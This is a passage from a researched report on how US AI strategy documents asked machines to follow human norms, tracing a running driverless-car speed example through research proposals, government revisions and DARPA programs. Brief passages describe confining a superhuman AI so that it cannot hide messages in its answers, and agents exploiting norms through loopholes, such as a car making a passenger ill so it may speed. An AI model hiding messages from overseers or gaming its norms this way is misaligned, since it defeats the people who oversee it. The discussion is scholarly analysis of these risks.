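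The constraints in C are either prohibitions or obligations, and the governor checks the prohibitions first. One prohibition forbids attacking a target close to a cultural landmark. If no prohibition applies, the governor checks whether any obligation requires the robot to fire. If none does, the robot holds its fire. If an obligation does require it to fire, the software compares weapons and firing positions to find the least destructive way to hit the target. When the governor blocks a response, it substitutes the "null response", in which the robot does not fire and continues its mission. Arkin and his colleagues later built a prototype of the governor in a robot simulator.

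Arkin hoped the architecture would be useful outside war. He told Robohub, a robotics news site, that he believed it could work for service robots that might do risky but nonlethal things. For the driverless car, P could be the speeds from 0 to 80 miles per hour. A prohibition would rule out speeds above 65, and an obligation to keep up with traffic would require a speed from 69 to 75. Since the governor puts prohibitions first, the car would drive at 65.

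Arkin's scheme therefore produces a definite decision where the norms sentence does not. But he chose this order of priority for decisions about killing, where firing wrongly is generally worse than holding fire wrongly. Breaking the speed limit by 7 miles per hour is less obviously worse than forcing a line of vehicles to brake. The null response is also hard to carry over to driving. A robot that does not fire usually leaves its target as it was, but a car on a highway has no harmless way of doing nothing, because someone may drive into it if it stops. The engineer would have to choose a default for each situation in which the governor might intervene.

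The engineer would also have to write the constraints. Arkin's task was easier than the one the council set, because states have written down the laws of war and lawyers have long argued over them, while nobody has done the same for merging politely in traffic. Even with written laws, people had to decide before each mission how certain the robot must be that a target is a combatant. Arkin also assumed that robots would eventually be able to tell combatants from civilians accurately enough.

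In the report's conclusion, Arkin called his first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". The security writer Bruce Schneier (2008) quoted this conclusion in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*.

### Safety engineering instead of ethics

Yampolskiy (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, argued that researchers should not try to give machines ethics. He wrote that ethical norms are not universal, so nobody could choose a "correct" code that would satisfy all of humanity. He added that a machine as ethical as a person would sometimes behave immorally, as people do, which would be unacceptable in a machine. He thought people instead need machines that are "inherently safe and law abiding".

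In an interview with MIRI, a research institute that works on AI safety, Yampolskiy said machine ethics aims to build an artificial ethicist that can make moral judgments about humanity. He was particularly worried about decisions over who lives and dies.

His proposal keeps formal norms but drops informal ones, so it would satisfy only half of the norms sentence. The practical advantage is that formal norms are written down, so an engineer can read the speed limit off a sign. Laws vary from place to place, as ethical norms do, but a car can look up which laws apply where it is, and courts settle disputes about what those laws mean.

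However, "safe" and "law abiding" can conflict. If a car going 65 mph in faster traffic causes more crashes than it would at 72, the lawful speed is not the safest one. The engineer would have to estimate the risks at both speeds and then decide, for instance, how many minor collisions are as bad as one fatal crash. That is a moral judgment, and Yampolskiy wanted to keep machines from making moral judgments about people. A person could make it in advance, but would need an ethical standard to do so.

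The council summarized Yampolskiy's approach as a precise conceptual framework for the architecture of an AI agent, which would ensure that the agent behaves safely. The chapter offers little that a carmaker could use, because Yampolskiy was mostly concerned with machines much more capable than people. One of his proposals was confinement, which means keeping such a machine in a sealed environment, where a car would be useless. People would ask the machine only "safe questions", which they could eventually answer without its help. For example, a scientist with two equally promising cancer treatments, each of which would take three years to develop and test, might ask which to try first. The answer is a single bit, so it would be hard for the machine to hide a message in it.

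Yampolskiy's chapter is more relevant to the word "verifiably". He set researchers the "grand challenge" of building self-improving AI systems that produce, for each new version, a proof of safety that outsiders can check. He reported that some people thought the challenge had no solution, or that nobody could prove a solution correct. A single bug would void every guarantee, and a short circuit could introduce one even after the designers had finished. The council thus cited the chapter as one approach to its research target, although the chapter treated a similar target as an open problem.

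### Fast rules, slow reasoning and social signals

The three approaches above would probably all keep the car at 65, because each puts the law first. The fourth comes from *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots*, a 2016 workshop paper by the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers, and is the only one the council linked to cultural norms.

As the council summarized it, an AI system would handle ethical issues at several levels. Pattern-matching rules would respond rapidly, while slower reasoning would let the system describe and justify its actions. It would use social signals to show users that it is trustworthy. Social processes that take even longer would enable it to follow cultural norms.

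All of these would be useful in a driverless car. At 65 miles per hour a car covers about 95 feet a second, so it needs a fast rule to brake when the truck in front brakes. It could use slower reasoning to explain to a passenger who is late for a flight why it will not go faster. For a social signal, the car might display a sign on the back to show other drivers that it keeps to the speed limit. Over several months, the manufacturer could collect records of honking and flashing headlights to learn what speeds people tolerate on a particular road. Other drivers might also get used to slow driverless cars and stop honking at them, which would mean that people had adapted their norm to the machine.

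This design gives informal norms more weight than the other three do, but it does not settle the car's speed. Engineers have to write the fast rules before the car has any experience of the road, and those rules alone may determine its speed. A rule that caps the speed would hold the car at 65, while a rule that matches nearby vehicles would bring it up to 72. Engineers would also have to decide which level prevails when two conflict, and whose reactions count. If the manufacturer treated every honk as a sign of a broken norm, the most impatient drivers would have the most influence on the car. The council dealt with all the levels in one sentence and did not discuss how they would fit together.

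### Training on labeled hard cases

Besides architectures, the council wanted researchers to create training data that "reflect an appropriate value system". The data would include examples of the preferred behavior in morally difficult situations. Some examples would be legal or ethical "corner cases", an engineering term for unusual combinations of conditions. Each of these cases would be labeled with an outcome or judgment that users can see.

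The council credited this idea to the Etzionis, who had suggested in one sentence that researchers collect ethical and legal puzzles, label each with the desired outcome and use them to train machine learning algorithms.

To apply this to the driverless car, researchers might collect thousands of highway scenes. For each one they would record the speed limit, the speed of the traffic, the weather and the gap to the car behind, and people would label the scene with the speed the car should drive. A learning algorithm would look for a pattern that connects the conditions to the labels, and the car would use that pattern to choose speeds in unlabeled scenes. This would help with norms that people find easier to recognize than to state, because nobody would have to write a rule.

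The people who label the scenes would not always agree. If six out of ten would drive at 65 and four would drive at 72, a majority vote gives 65, while the average is 67.8, a speed none of them chose. Researchers could also keep all ten answers, but the car would still have to drive at one speed. The council did not say how to combine judgments, who should make them or who decides that a value system is "appropriate".

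Labels from courts would avoid some of this disagreement, since a judge has already decided the case. But courts mostly see drivers who crashed or got a ticket, and very few who drove at 72 and got home safely. A car that learned from court cases might learn much more about what drivers get punished for than about what other drivers tolerate.

Another difficulty is that corner cases are unusual, so the next one may not resemble any in the data. Even a user who can see the label on every training example cannot see what the algorithm learned from them. In Strategy 4, the council noted that deep learning, which was behind many of the advances of the time, is opaque to users, and that methods with built-in explanations are generally less accurate. The Etzionis also suggested using labeled cases to develop guardians. A guardian that learned from such data could be as opaque as the system it oversees,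 and opacity was one of the Etzionis' reasons for wanting guardians.

Training on examples also fits poorly with the demand for verification, because there is no written norm to check the car against, only more examples. Researchers could set aside a thousand labeled scenes and find that the car agrees with the labels in 980 of them. This would be useful, but it tests only a sample and would not show what the car will do in the next scene.

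### Resolving conflicts between values

The council also called for "values-based conflict resolution", in which an AI system could apply principles where strict rules are impracticable, but it gave no example of such a principle.

The simplest method is a fixed ranking of rules. Kasenberg and colleagues used one for their shopping robot, whose user wanted a pair of glasses and a watch but had given it only enough money for one of them. The robot had a rule to leave the store with everything the user wanted and a rule against stealing. It did not steal, because the researchers had assumed that the rule against stealing ranked higher. When asked why it had not brought everything, it could reply that doing so would have broken more important rules. This explanation is clear, but it only repeats the ranking that the researchers gave the robot.

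The robot also gave any new rule priority over older ones. In a car that worked this way, a passenger who said "you must keep up with the traffic" would override the speed limit. Kasenberg and colleagues knew this was a limitation and suggested that a later version might ask users where a new rule should rank. They also suggested that some moral rules might have to be permanent, so that malicious users could not delete them.

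Weights are an alternative to a ranking. An engineer could give the car a cost for each mile per hour above the limit, a, and a cost for each mile per hour below the speed of the traffic, b. For a speed v between 65 and 72, the total cost is

a(v − 65) + b(72 − v)

and the car chooses the speed with the lowest cost. If a is larger than b, that speed is 65. If b is larger, it is 72. If they are equal, every speed in between costs the same. An engineer who prefers a compromise can square both differences, and with equal weights the car then drives at 68.5, which breaks the speed limit and still holds up the traffic.

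The formula settles the conflict only after someone has chosen a, b and whether to square the differences, and making those choices means deciding how far to follow the law and how far to follow the other drivers. The council was probably right that strict rules cannot cover every situation on a road, but verification requires a strict criterion, so a program cannot check whether a car follows a principle as vague as "be considerate". If the engineer writes down the weights, a program can verify that the car applies them, though this does not show that the car conforms to any existing norm.

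### How developers specify behavior now

Developers of large language models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, now write documents in ordinary prose that describe how a model should behave, and use them in training. This removes some of the translation work that worried the council. Developers don't have to define "considerate" in logic, because the model has learned from human writing how people use the word. But they cannot prove that a model follows such a document in every situation, so they have to test it on examples.

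Other researchers still write norms formally. In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) divides their methods into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. In top-down methods, researchers state norms as obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and a system reasons from them. People can follow the reasoning, but these methods often perform poorly in large, uncertain environments. In bottom-up methods, a system learns from data or by trial and error, with penalties for forbidden actions. These methods handle complexity better but don't guarantee what the system has learned. In Alcaraz's hybrid system, an agent learns by trial and error while advisors with explicit norms judge its behavior. The advisors are rather like the Etzionis' monitor, except that the agent also learns from their judgments.

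Several of the problems from 2016 remain. Alcaraz notes that people often have to write the norms by hand, and that it may be even harder to find the reasons that suspend a norm or bring it back into force. Speeding may be excusable on the way to the hospital, for instance, but not past a school at the end of the school day. The thesis includes an algorithm that tries to extract such reasons automatically. It also describes "norm avoidance", in which an agent learns to exploit the norms rather than follow them as the designer expected. A car allowed to speed when a passenger is ill, for example, might learn to take corners so sharply that it makes a passenger ill.

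*Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) addresses conflicting norms with a simulated self-driving car. An emergency vehicle needs to pass, but the car would have to cross a solid line to make way. It can cross the line or stay in its lane until the line becomes dashed. The car's preferences depend on the legal context, so it prefers to stay in its lane when the rule about the line governs and to move over when the duty to yield does. This is more flexible than a fixed ranking of norms, but people still have to specify the contexts and the preferences for each.

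The method suits the emergency vehicle because traffic law specifies when a driver should give way. It would be harder to use for the car at 65, because the law has no exception for drivers keeping up with traffic. An engineer who added one would be deciding that the informal norm takes priority over the law. Constant and colleagues also set a lower standard than the council, which in 2016 wanted conformity that someone could verify. They want AI agents to act lawfully "like we do, more often than not".

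## How the 2019 update kept the sentence and narrowed the research aim

The National Science and Technology Council's 2019 revision of the plan left the body of Strategy 3 almost unchanged. The norms sentence is on page 20, below a shaded box of new text, and still begins "When AI agents act autonomously". The revision also kept the subsections on fairness and transparency, on building ethical AI, and on architectures for ethical AI, as well as a misprint in the title of Arkin's report on military robots.

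The executive summary did change. The 2016 summary stated that people expect AI technologies to follow human norms. In the 2019 summary, the council did not mention norms and instead called for research on AI systems that "incorporate ethical, legal, and societal concerns through technical mechanisms".

That left only the narrower version, in the body, so the norms sentence no longer covered programs that merely advise people.

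The council may have dropped the sentence partly to save space, since the 2019 summary gives each strategy only a title and one further sentence, and for Strategy 3 the council used that sentence for the research aim. But it also changed the aim. In 2016 it had asked for systems that verifiably conform to existing laws, social norms and ethics, and that request is still in the body. The new aim of incorporating concerns is much easier to meet, because a concern doesn't set a rule that a system can break. A carmaker could claim to have incorporated society's concern about speeding by showing the speed limit on the dashboard, even if its cars exceed that limit.

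### Trust, explanation and context

The new summary sentence shortens one in the shaded box, where the council wrote that more research is needed on architectures that incorporate ethical, legal and societal concerns through mechanisms "such as transparency and explainability". A system is transparent if people can see how it works, and explainable if it can give reasons for its results that they understand. The council named no other mechanisms, though its wording allowed for them. It also listed recent DARPA and National Science Foundation programs beside the text, under the heading of explainability, fairness and transparency.

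Both mechanisms serve the larger aim of trustworthiness. The council wrote of a "growing realization" that AI systems must be trustworthy, and noted that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the G7's innovation ministers had encouraged research to increase both trust in AI and its adoption. In the plans, *trustworthy AI* is a collective name for properties such as reliability, safety, fairness, transparency and accountability. The council wrote in the update's introduction that "truly trustworthy AI requires explainable AI".

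In 2016 the council had made the more modest claim that "appropriate trust of AI systems requires explainability", which it quoted in the 2019 text on human-AI collaboration. By that account, an explanation helps people decide how far to trust a system, and a good explanation can show that the system does not deserve trust. For example, a doctor who sees that a program diagnosed pneumonia from a smudge on the scanner can sensibly ignore the diagnosis.

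Making trust the aim also puts the user at the center. In its overview of the strategies, the council described systems that are "trusted by their users", act in ways those users find acceptable, and do what the users intended. The norms sentence protects other people as well. Passengers might trust a driverless car that always gets them to work on time, while cyclists distrust it because it passes too close to them at 40 miles per hour. Researchers studying whether the car is trustworthy could include the cyclists, since safety and fairness are on the list of properties, but a survey of passengers would miss them.

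The box says that ethical decisions "may also be heavily context- or application-dependent", so researchers may need to work with experts in the field where a system will operate. The 2016 text already said that ethical issues vary with culture, religion and beliefs. The 2019 remark adds that they can also vary with the job a system does, which matters a good deal for informal norms. For example, a robot that speaks loudly enough for a factory floor would be too loud for a library, and a librarian could tell an engineer so. The council suggested whom to consult but did not say what to do if the experts disagree.

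### Why an explanation is not compliance

A machine can be explainable and still break a formal norm. Suppose the driverless car from the earlier sections drives at 72 miles per hour where the limit is 65, and its screen reads, "Matching surrounding traffic. Speed limit exceeded by 7." The passenger understands what the car is doing and why, but the car is still speeding. A machine can also follow the norm without being explainable, as when a car never exceeds 65 even though its own engineers cannot say how its software chooses a speed.

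An explanation can still help people find out that a system has broken a norm. It adds little for speeding, which a police officer can detect with a radar gun, but it matters much more for norms about the reasons for a decision. If a bank's program refuses a woman a loan, the refusal alone breaks no norm. But if the program reports that it marked her down for a gap in employment, and the gap was maternity leave, she may have grounds for a complaint. Without that explanation, someone would probably have to compare hundreds of decisions to notice a pattern.

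The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society with over 3,000 members, described this use of explanation in its reply to the government's 2018 request for information. AAAI (2018) wrote that very few AI systems could explain their reasoning and gave several reasons why they should, two of which concern failures. Explanations would help developers find and repair errors, and help people examine a decision afterwards, possibly for legal purposes.

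In the loan example, though, the explanation helps only because the woman already knows the norm that a bank should not count maternity leave against her. The explanation also has to be accurate. If the program gives "insufficient income" as its reason when it refused her because of the gap in employment, the explanation hides the breach. And because it comes after the refusal, it may help her appeal but cannot prevent the unfair treatment.

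In the 2016 text, the council wanted transparency only so that people could interpret a system's decisions and examine them for bias. It dealt with conformity to norms under a separate heading. In the 2019 box, transparency became a way of building ethical concerns into the system itself. This change narrowed the research aim, because an agency could fund years of successful work on explanations without anyone learning how to make a machine follow a norm such as waiting its turn.

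The narrower aim was defensible because the council had called conformity a very challenging task, and researchers may need to see why a system acts before they can correct it. Explanations are also easier to test than conformity to unwritten norms. A researcher could show people a system's explanations and check whether they then predict its next decision more accurately. But this would measure how well people understand the system, not whether it follows their norms, since people could also correctly predict that a robot will push in front of them.

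### What the government asked in 2018

The council revised the plan after a public consultation that outside groups had campaigned for. In May 2018 the White House held a closed-door meeting on AI and industry. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research group focused on privacy and civil liberties, then joined scientific societies and nearly 100 experts to petition OSTP for a chance to comment, according to EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018).

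The request appeared in the Federal Register on September 26 as the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2018). Officials asked whether and how they should revise the plan. They invited suggestions for the "addition, removal, or modification of strategic aims" and comments on how the government had carried out the existing ones. Respondents had one month and at most ten pages. The notice listed the seven strategies only by title, so anyone who wanted to comment on the norms sentence had to find it in the plan.

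The council counted "nearly 50" responses, and NITRD's *AI RFI Responses 2018* (2018) lists 46. An unsigned summary covering 42 respondents later became public through EPIC's freedom of information request to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a federal advisory body. NSCAI's summary, *Trends in Responses to the RFI on the Update to the 2016*, refers to the June 2019 update as already published, so this version cannot have guided the officials who wrote the update. Among the items it omits is *RFI Response* (2018), a joint letter from four computing societies (AAAI, ACM, CRA and SIAM) that broadly supported a revision and did not discuss Strategy 3.

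The summary lists nine main themes. Most concern practical needs in research and adoption, such as better datasets, a trained workforce, cooperation between government and companies, and fewer official obstacles. Two are closer to Strategy 3: removing bias from data and creating "a larger focus on ethics". NSCAI also sorted some respondents by topic, with nine under bias, five under explainability and four under transparency, but it had no topic for social norms or conformity to law.

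The council had some public support for its emphasis on transparency and explainability, but not all respondents thought these would be enough. According to NSCAI's summary of its response, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned that pursuing transparency would not guarantee an accurate or unbiased result. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) listed explanation among seven principles, which also included auditing, testing and ways for people to challenge decisions. It also wanted institutions to answer for the decisions of the algorithms they use, even if nobody can explain in detail how those decisions were reached.

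### What respondents wrote about norms

IBM's *Response to RFI on National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2018) came closest to the norms sentence, stating that AI systems working with people should follow laws and ethical norms "suitable for a specific task, context, and culture". The passage mainly concerns systems that advise human decision makers, which the narrower version of the norms sentence leaves out. Because the norms depend on the task, an AI math tutor and an AI mental health screener could properly give different replies to a lonely user.

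The council had proposed in 2016 that systems be taught norms by example, but the IBM researchers saw a difficulty with this. A system that learns from data may find a route to its goal that the examples did not rule out. A delivery robot trained on scenes of people queuing at a counter, for instance, might learn not to push in front of anyone but still skip the queue by collecting its parcel through the staff entrance. IBM also treated explanation as separate from good behavior, since designers who have removed unwanted bias from a system and given it suitable values still have to convey this to the people who use it or are affected by its decisions. In the 2019 summary, by contrast, the council asked for technical mechanisms and did not say that systems should follow norms.

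AAAI wrote more about how little researchers knew. It reported that it was "still not clear" how to embed ethical principles, moral values or even professional codes of conduct in machines. Professional codes are already written down, so the problem extended beyond unwritten manners. The society also asked how AI systems could learn which behavior is appropriate in social interactions, and wrote that hand-coded knowledge and learning from text had so far failed to teach them this. That judgment is now dated, because large language models have learned a good deal about manners from text, although a system that has learned that interrupting is rude may still interrupt.

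AAAI asked for datasets that describe situations together with the ethical and unethical actions a system could take in them. This resembles the council's proposal for labeled hard cases, but usefully adds wrong answers. AAAI also used the phrase "technical mechanisms", which later appeared in the 2019 summary. Officials may have borrowed it, since the council cited AAAI's response elsewhere in the update. But AAAI wanted mechanisms that record measurements of a system's behavior and surroundings. For the driverless car, that would mean logging its speed and the posted limit, which would reveal speeding more reliably than the car's explanation of its actions.

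EPIC disagreed with part of what the norms sentence seems to imply, writing that "individuals, not machines, are responsible for the consequences of automated processes". It asked the government to adopt the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, twelve principles that over 250 organizations and experts had endorsed. Two of the principles are rights for individuals, including the right to have a person make the final decision. The other ten place duties or prohibitions on institutions and governments, so a complaint about a hospital robot that treats a patient badly would go to the hospital.

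EPIC nevertheless used norms to judge what machines do. It argued that automated decisions should not be "normatively unfair" by the norms of their specific context, and that outcomes alone are not enough to assess this. It also warned that a system will reflect the norms and biases of the people in its training data, which may not suit the place where it is later used. For example, a car that learned to drive in one city might drive far too aggressively for another.

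The Institute for Defense Analyses, which runs research centers for the government, also discussed norms in its response, according to NSCAI's notes. In NSCAI's account, Haugh, Kaminski and colleagues (2018) wrote in *RFI Response* of social processes that "enable the system to abide by cultural norms". These words and those around them come directly from the 2016 plan, so it is unclear whether the institute was endorsing the idea or only describing the plan.

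In their comments on Strategy 3, AAAI, IBM, EPIC and MITRE (a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers) neither quote the norms sentence nor ask the council to change it. NSCAI's notes record no such request from anyone else, but they are very short and could easily have left out a remark about one sentence on page 26. The entry for OpenAI, for example, consists of three recommendations, on safety research, talent and measuring technology that people could use for good or harm.

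### Requests for more precise aims

Several respondents wanted the plan to be more definite. MITRE (2018) objected to the passage in which the council declined to define research agendas for individual agencies. It wanted the council to turn the strategies from "ideals for agencies to consider" into specific outcomes, each with a lead agency. The Select Committee would regularly track progress.

MITRE made its proposal for the plan as a whole and wrote no target for Strategy 3. Applied to the norms sentence, the proposal might have produced a target such as a delivery robot that waits its turn in 95 of 100 crowded shops by 2022, with the National Science Foundation in charge. Someone would then have had to define waiting one's turn. MITRE thought the three research areas in Strategy 3 remained critical and wanted to add a fourth, on the social and psychological effects of introducing AI agents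 into organizations.

MITRE's reason for the addition, which is also relevant to the norms sentence, was that people may treat AI systems as persons even while knowing that they are not. Its example was bias in programs that predict whether convicts will reoffend. Such bias comes partly from human prejudice in the training data and partly from other causes, such as too few examples from minority groups. MITRE concluded that researchers should treat it neither simply as human bias nor as a fault in a mathematical tool. A judge who holds the program to the norm for a prejudiced colleague could therefore miss the causes other than prejudice.

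EPIC requested something closer to an operational requirement, "context-specific benchmarks" to show when a system is ready for use and when society's norms have changed so much that the system is no longer acceptable. It did not propose any benchmarks. IBM also asked for benchmarks for explainability, fairness and security. Workday, a business software company, wanted more specific definitions, and the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wanted Strategy 3 to cover "algorithmic accountability", according to NSCAI.

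Other respondents took the opposite view, including the Software & Information Industry Association, which asked the council not to mandate specific research plans for agencies, though it favored assessing the ethics of AI separately in each domain. In 2019, the council kept its disclaimer about research agendas and set no measurable outcome for Strategy 3. The box's remark about context agrees with the comments from IBM, EPIC and the software association, which may have influenced it.

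### Endorsement or leftover text

The norms sentence may have survived because officials still agreed with it. The council wrote that the old text provides "observations and context that remain important today". On its web page for the update, it wrote that feedback had "affirmed the continued relevance of each part" of the 2016 plan. Agencies had carried out their own assessments besides the public consultation, so officials had more than one opportunity to object. Somebody also edited the old text in at least one place, adding a note to a footnote in Strategy 4 that a cybersecurity plan was "being updated in 2019".

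The council kept the original text of all seven strategies, so nobody had to justify keeping the norms sentence. The council also warned that some of the old details might be out of date. The consultation is weak evidence that respondents agreed with the sentence, because officials had asked about strategic aims and then reported that nobody wanted to remove a strategy. A respondent who thought research on ethics was important would have supported keeping Strategy 3 even if she disagreed with its first sentence or hadn't read it. Any official who did check the old text closely missed that it gives the wrong title for Arkin's report.

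The passages that officials newly wrote for the 2019 update are a better guide to what they wanted that year. Neither the summary nor the shaded box mentions norms. In the box, the council praised the 2016 plan as "prescient" for identifying privacy, fairness and transparency by design, and architectures for ethical AI as research themes. It left out "Building ethical AI", the subsection that asks for conformity to social norms. This may have been an oversight, since architectures for ethical AI involve some of the same issues.

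The norms sentence most likely stayed because the council had decided to reprint everything around it. Officials presumably did not object to it, since they made minor edits elsewhere and could have cut it. They had begun asking researchers for something else, but there is no sign that they had decided people should stop expecting machines to follow human norms.

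## Federal research programmes that tried to measure norm-following

The government has published two progress reports on agencies' research under the plans, both organized by strategy. A program that measured whether machines follow human norms would fit best under Strategy 3, but none of the later report's entries for that strategy describes research on norms. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran most of the programs that came closest, but the National Science and Technology Council did not credit it with any work on Strategy 3.

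### What agencies reported

NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* appeared in November 2019 and covered the eight strategies in that year's plan. According to MeriTalk's *Feds Advancing AI R&D, OSTP Report Finds*, it highlighted 23 agencies and called their activities "responsive to and well-aligned with" the plan. The agencies helped produce this favorable assessment. UC Davis' *Federal Progress Report on Advancing AI R&D* (2019) reproduces an email from Henry Kautz, a division director at the National Science Foundation, who wrote that his division and its parent directorate were "deeply involved in creating this report".

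Even so, agencies seem to have produced little on ethics. The report claimed that "a number of" them had started research on ethical, legal and societal implications, but Federal Times' *Can the federal government be sure its AI isn't biased* (2019) found it far from specific. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, was "applying and extending" its existing tools so that AI would not "unfairly or illegally disadvantage individuals". The words "unfairly" and "illegally" roughly correspond to informal and formal norms, but the department did not explain how it applied the tools or how it would know whether they had worked. Federal Times' other examples concern fairness, bias and explanation, and none is a study of social norms.

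A table in the National Science and Technology Council's more detailed *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024) lists 13 of 21 federal bodies as having made some effort on Strategy 3. Much of that effort went into rules for the agencies' own use of AI or advice for others. NASA drafted ethical principles, the Department of Education was preparing a toolkit for teachers, and the patent office issued guidance on whom to name as the inventor when AI has helped with an invention. The Department of Agriculture supported work on governing AI in farming, including outreach through museum exhibits.

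The National Science Foundation's Designing Accountable Software Systems program is the closest of the actual research projects to the norms sentence. It brings computer scientists together with researchers in law and the social sciences to study and formally write down how software and its social and legal surroundings affect each other. This could help with verification, which needs a written norm. But the program covers software in general, and its entry mentions neither norms nor any results.

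Another possible candidate appears under Strategy 2 of the report, on collaboration between people and AI. The council wrote that the National Institute of Standards and Technology was developing ways to measure how well a system "maintains safe functionality within societal contexts". That might eventually include whether a robot behaves politely in a crowded corridor, though the word "safe" suggests that the institute was more interested in whether the robot avoids collisions.

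The council warned that the report was not exhaustive and left out some smaller and classified activities. The absence of norms from the report is therefore weak evidence that no agency studied them, but better evidence that, by 2024, officials did not see Strategy 3 as a request for such studies.

### Recognizing, predicting and conforming

A new employee who notices that her colleagues bring in cake on their birthdays has recognized a norm. If she can also tell how much they would grumble about someone who brought crackers instead, she can predict their judgment. Conforming to the norm would require her to bring a cake on her own birthday, and she could have both abilities without doing so.

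Researchers need a different test for each of these abilities. To test recognition, they might show the machine a conversation and ask whether anybody was rude. To test prediction, they would ask it what a group of people would think of a remark, or what a particular person would do next, and compare its answer with what the people actually thought or did. To test conformity, they have to watch how the machine itself behaves, preferably when being polite gets in the way of its task.

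The norms sentence is about behavior, so only conformity would satisfy it. Recognition and prediction still matter, because a machine that cannot recognize a norm will follow it only by luck or because an engineer built in the right behavior. But a machine could score high on either and still behave very badly, just as a pickpocket can be good at predicting what people on a train will find suspicious and use that skill to steal from them.

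### Explanations and fairness

In the 2019 plan, the council named two programs beside Strategy 3 that fit its new emphasis on explanation and fairness. One was DARPA's Explainable AI program, which research teams worked on from 2017 to 2021.

Federal Times described one of its results. The researchers gave an AI system a picture of a bird. The system identified the bird as a downy woodpecker and wrote a sentence mentioning the red spot on its crown. A second neural network, trained together with the one that classified the picture, composed the sentence. The government's report emphasized that the answers were not written in advance, and that explanations let people find and correct a system's mistakes.

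Identifying a woodpecker involves no human norm. Training the two networks together is meant to connect the explanatory sentence to the classification, but it does not guarantee that the sentence gives the real reason for it. The program's researchers studied whether explanations helped people understand an AI system, work with it and trust it to the right degree, so they mainly measured the explanations' effect on users.

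The other program, Fairness in AI, came from the National Science Foundation and Amazon, which in 2019 each offered up to $10 million over three years. University researchers applied for grants and proposed what fairness should mean in their own projects. Fairness is easier to measure than most norms, because researchers can turn some versions of it into arithmetic. One common version compares approval rates:

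gap = | P(approved | group A) − P(approved | group B) |

If a bank's program approves 60 of every 100 applicants from one group and 45 of every 100 from another, the gap is 15 percentage points. A tester can compute this gap from the program's actual decisions, so it is a test of conformity. It is much closer to what the council wanted in 2016 than a sentence about a woodpecker is. But it covers only one norm, and only after someone has decided that fairness requires equal approval rates.

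A study funded by the National Science Foundation and featured in the 2016–2019 progress report found that fairness criteria generally do not improve people's well-being over time and "may in fact cause harm in certain cases". For example, the bank could close its gap by lending to 15 more people in every 100 from the second group. If most of these borrowers could not repay, they would end up with debts and damaged credit records, even though the bank would now pass the test.

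A project in the later progress report has a similar problem. The National Institute of Justice was supporting work in New Jersey to revise a tool that recommends which defendants to release before trial, after critics called it biased. The National Science and Technology Council listed the aims as reducing pretrial detention and racial disparities while maintaining public safety, and reported no results. Researchers can measure all three, but someone has to decide how much of one to give up for another.

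### Detecting norms in conversation

DARPA's Computational Cultural Understanding program, announced in 2021, explicitly dealt with social norms. It was meant to produce software that could help American military personnel talk to people from other cultures, for instance by detecting that a negotiation was going badly because someone had unwittingly caused offense. The software only has to point out norms, which the people using it have to follow.

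NormSAGE, a system from the computer scientist Yi Fung and colleagues, is an example of such software. It prompts a large language model, originally GPT-3, to identify the norms relevant to a conversation. One might be that, in the speakers' culture, a guest should decline a gift once or twice before accepting it. The system then uses the model again to check whether the proposed norm is correct and whether the conversation supports it. It can use the same kind of check to assess whether a speaker followed or broke a norm.

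In a study by Fung and colleagues, human raters found the norms from NormSAGE more relevant and insightful than those from simpler methods. The model had learned the norms from text and the raters judged whether it had them right, so nobody at DARPA had to write a list of them.

But these tests measure whether a system can recognise norms, not whether it follows them. The system reads about a guest who took the gift too eagerly, but it never has to act as a guest. A chatbot built on the same language model might identify the mistake perfectly and still accept the first offer too quickly when negotiating for a customer. Researchers would have to test it in a negotiation to find out.

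The council did not list this program under Strategy 2 or Strategy 3 in its 2020–2024 report. The program resembles some of what the plans called for, but that is not evidence that DARPA started it because of the plans.

### Machines that choose as a particular medic would

DARPA's In the Moment, the most thoroughly measured of these programs, concerns triage, or deciding which injured people to treat first. DARPA announced it in March 2022 as an attempt to measure how closely an algorithm matches trusted human decision makers when there is no agreed right answer (DARPA, 2022). The council's 2020–2024 report placed the program under Strategy 2, so officials evidently regarded it as research on collaboration rather than ethics.

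Matt Turek, who managed the program at its launch, said that the lack of a right answer ruled out the usual way of evaluating AI, which requires people to agree on the correct outputs. DARPA contrasted triage with self-driving cars, where it said algorithms can rely on such agreement. The contrast is slightly overstated, since people disagree about whether a car should break the speed limit to keep up with traffic.

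DARPA's In the Moment program deals with decisions for which experts share no norm. If experienced medics disagree about whom to treat first, an engineer cannot build a machine that does what medics in general would do. DARPA's solution was to match the AI to one medic at a time, with the aim that it decide as that particular expert would. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, from the team that evaluates the program, contrast this with the usual "universal and static" approaches to alignment in their slides, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*.

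### How researchers describe a medic

To match a medic's decisions, researchers need to describe how she makes them. They use a few attributes, each of which measures how much weight a person gives to one consideration. DARPA chose Raytheon BBN Technologies and Soar Technology to find and quantify these attributes, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research to build the algorithms, and CACI International to evaluate the algorithms (DARPA, 2023). DARPA (2024) also mentions advisers on ethical, legal and societal implications.

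The attributes changed as the work went on. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes an early dataset, for which researchers chose attributes from earlier literature and interviews with triage experts. Each scenario has background, a question and several possible answers, which the researchers labeled as showing a high or low level of an attribute such as risk aversion. *ALIGN* (2025) lists the dataset's six attributes as protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism.

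McVay and colleagues used four others. "Merit focus", which is close to moral desert, is the extent to which a medic considers patients' moral responsibility for what happened. "Affiliation focus" is the extent to which she puts members of her own military unit first. The other two are how far she protects herself from danger and whether she looks for more casualties or stays with the patients she has.

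DARPA does not regard the list of attributes as settled. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) for small companies considering a related research contract, the agency wrote, "We need to understand what to align to." It wanted the companies to try other ways of describing people and to find attributes that predict trust. An attribute could therefore be added to the list because it makes medics more willing to hand over a decision, even if nobody thinks it is a good basis for the decision.

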